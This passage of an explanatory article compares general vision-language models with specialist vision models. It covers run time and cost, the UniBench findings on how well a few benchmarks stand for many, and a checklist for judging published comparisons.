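Di and colleagues write that generators are one to three orders of magnitude slower than specialists. That holds for most of their table, but SAM 3 guided by a language model is less than twice as fast as Qwen-Edit. Most of the SAM 3 system's time presumably goes to the language model's reasoning. The closed generators returned one to three images per minute, but the measured times include network delays and queues, and a user could send many requests at once.

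Prompt chains can also be expensive. The EPFL researchers paid $232 to segment 500 images with GPT-4o, about 46 cents each, and $306 to estimate surface orientation in ten images with o1. The cost depends heavily on the model, since running all the tasks with Gemini 2.0 Flash cost only about $50.

### Whether a few tests can stand for many

A comparison on one or two benchmarks takes little work, but its result may not hold on others. Al-Tahan, Garrido and colleagues (2024) tested 59 open models on 53 benchmarks in *UniBench*. Nearly all the models were dual-encoder models like CLIP. LLaVA-1.5, which answers in text, appeared only in a side experiment.

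ImageNet accuracy correlated weakly or negatively with the models' scores on 18 of the 53 benchmarks. A two-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from the 1990s, classifies 99% of the digits correctly. None of the 59 models matched it, even though the training data of many of them contains millions of captions with digits, and better prompts didn't close the gap.

Increasing model size from 86 million to 1 billion parameters improved performance by 17.4% on most kinds of benchmark, but by only 3.4% on relations and reasoning. NegCLIP did best on relations with only 86 million parameters. Its developers had trained it to reject wrong captions much like those in some of the relation tests, so its lead may partly come from having trained on a similar task.

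The full set takes more than two hours per model, so Al-Tahan and colleagues also picked a short set that runs in five minutes. For each type of task, they chose the benchmark that correlated best with the others of its type.

| Type of task | Chosen benchmark | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | ImageNet | 0.82 |
| Counting | CountBench | 0.76 |
| Relations | Visual Genome attributes | 0.57 |
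| Spatial reasoning | dSprites position | 0.29 |

A single test is a reasonably good proxy for object recognition, but not for spatial reasoning. Correlations between tests may also differ for models that answer in text, because their scores depend partly on prompts and output mappings that dual-encoder models don't need. A short set of tests is useful for spotting a model that has clearly failed to learn something, but someone choosing a model for spatial work should test it on that work.

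### A checklist for published comparisons

- **Training.** Check whether the specialist trained on the benchmark's training split, and what the general model's developer has disclosed about both the dataset and the task.
- **Contamination.** Look for scores on new or altered items, with a clean model or a specialist for reference. Example pictures aren't enough.
- **Specialist.** Check that it is a strong, recent one, and whether it also ran through any prompt chain that the general model had to use.
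- **Images.** Both systems should have the same test images, class list and metric. Treat a difference smaller than the margin of error as a tie.
- **Prompt and output mapping.** Find out who chose them, on which images, and whether every model got the same number of attempts.
- **Failures.** See how many replies were refusals or unusable, and whether they count as errors.
- **Version.** A closed model needs an exact version name or test date, and its settings.
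- **Purpose.** Decide whether accuracy, unfamiliar images, range or cost matters most, and check that the study measured it.
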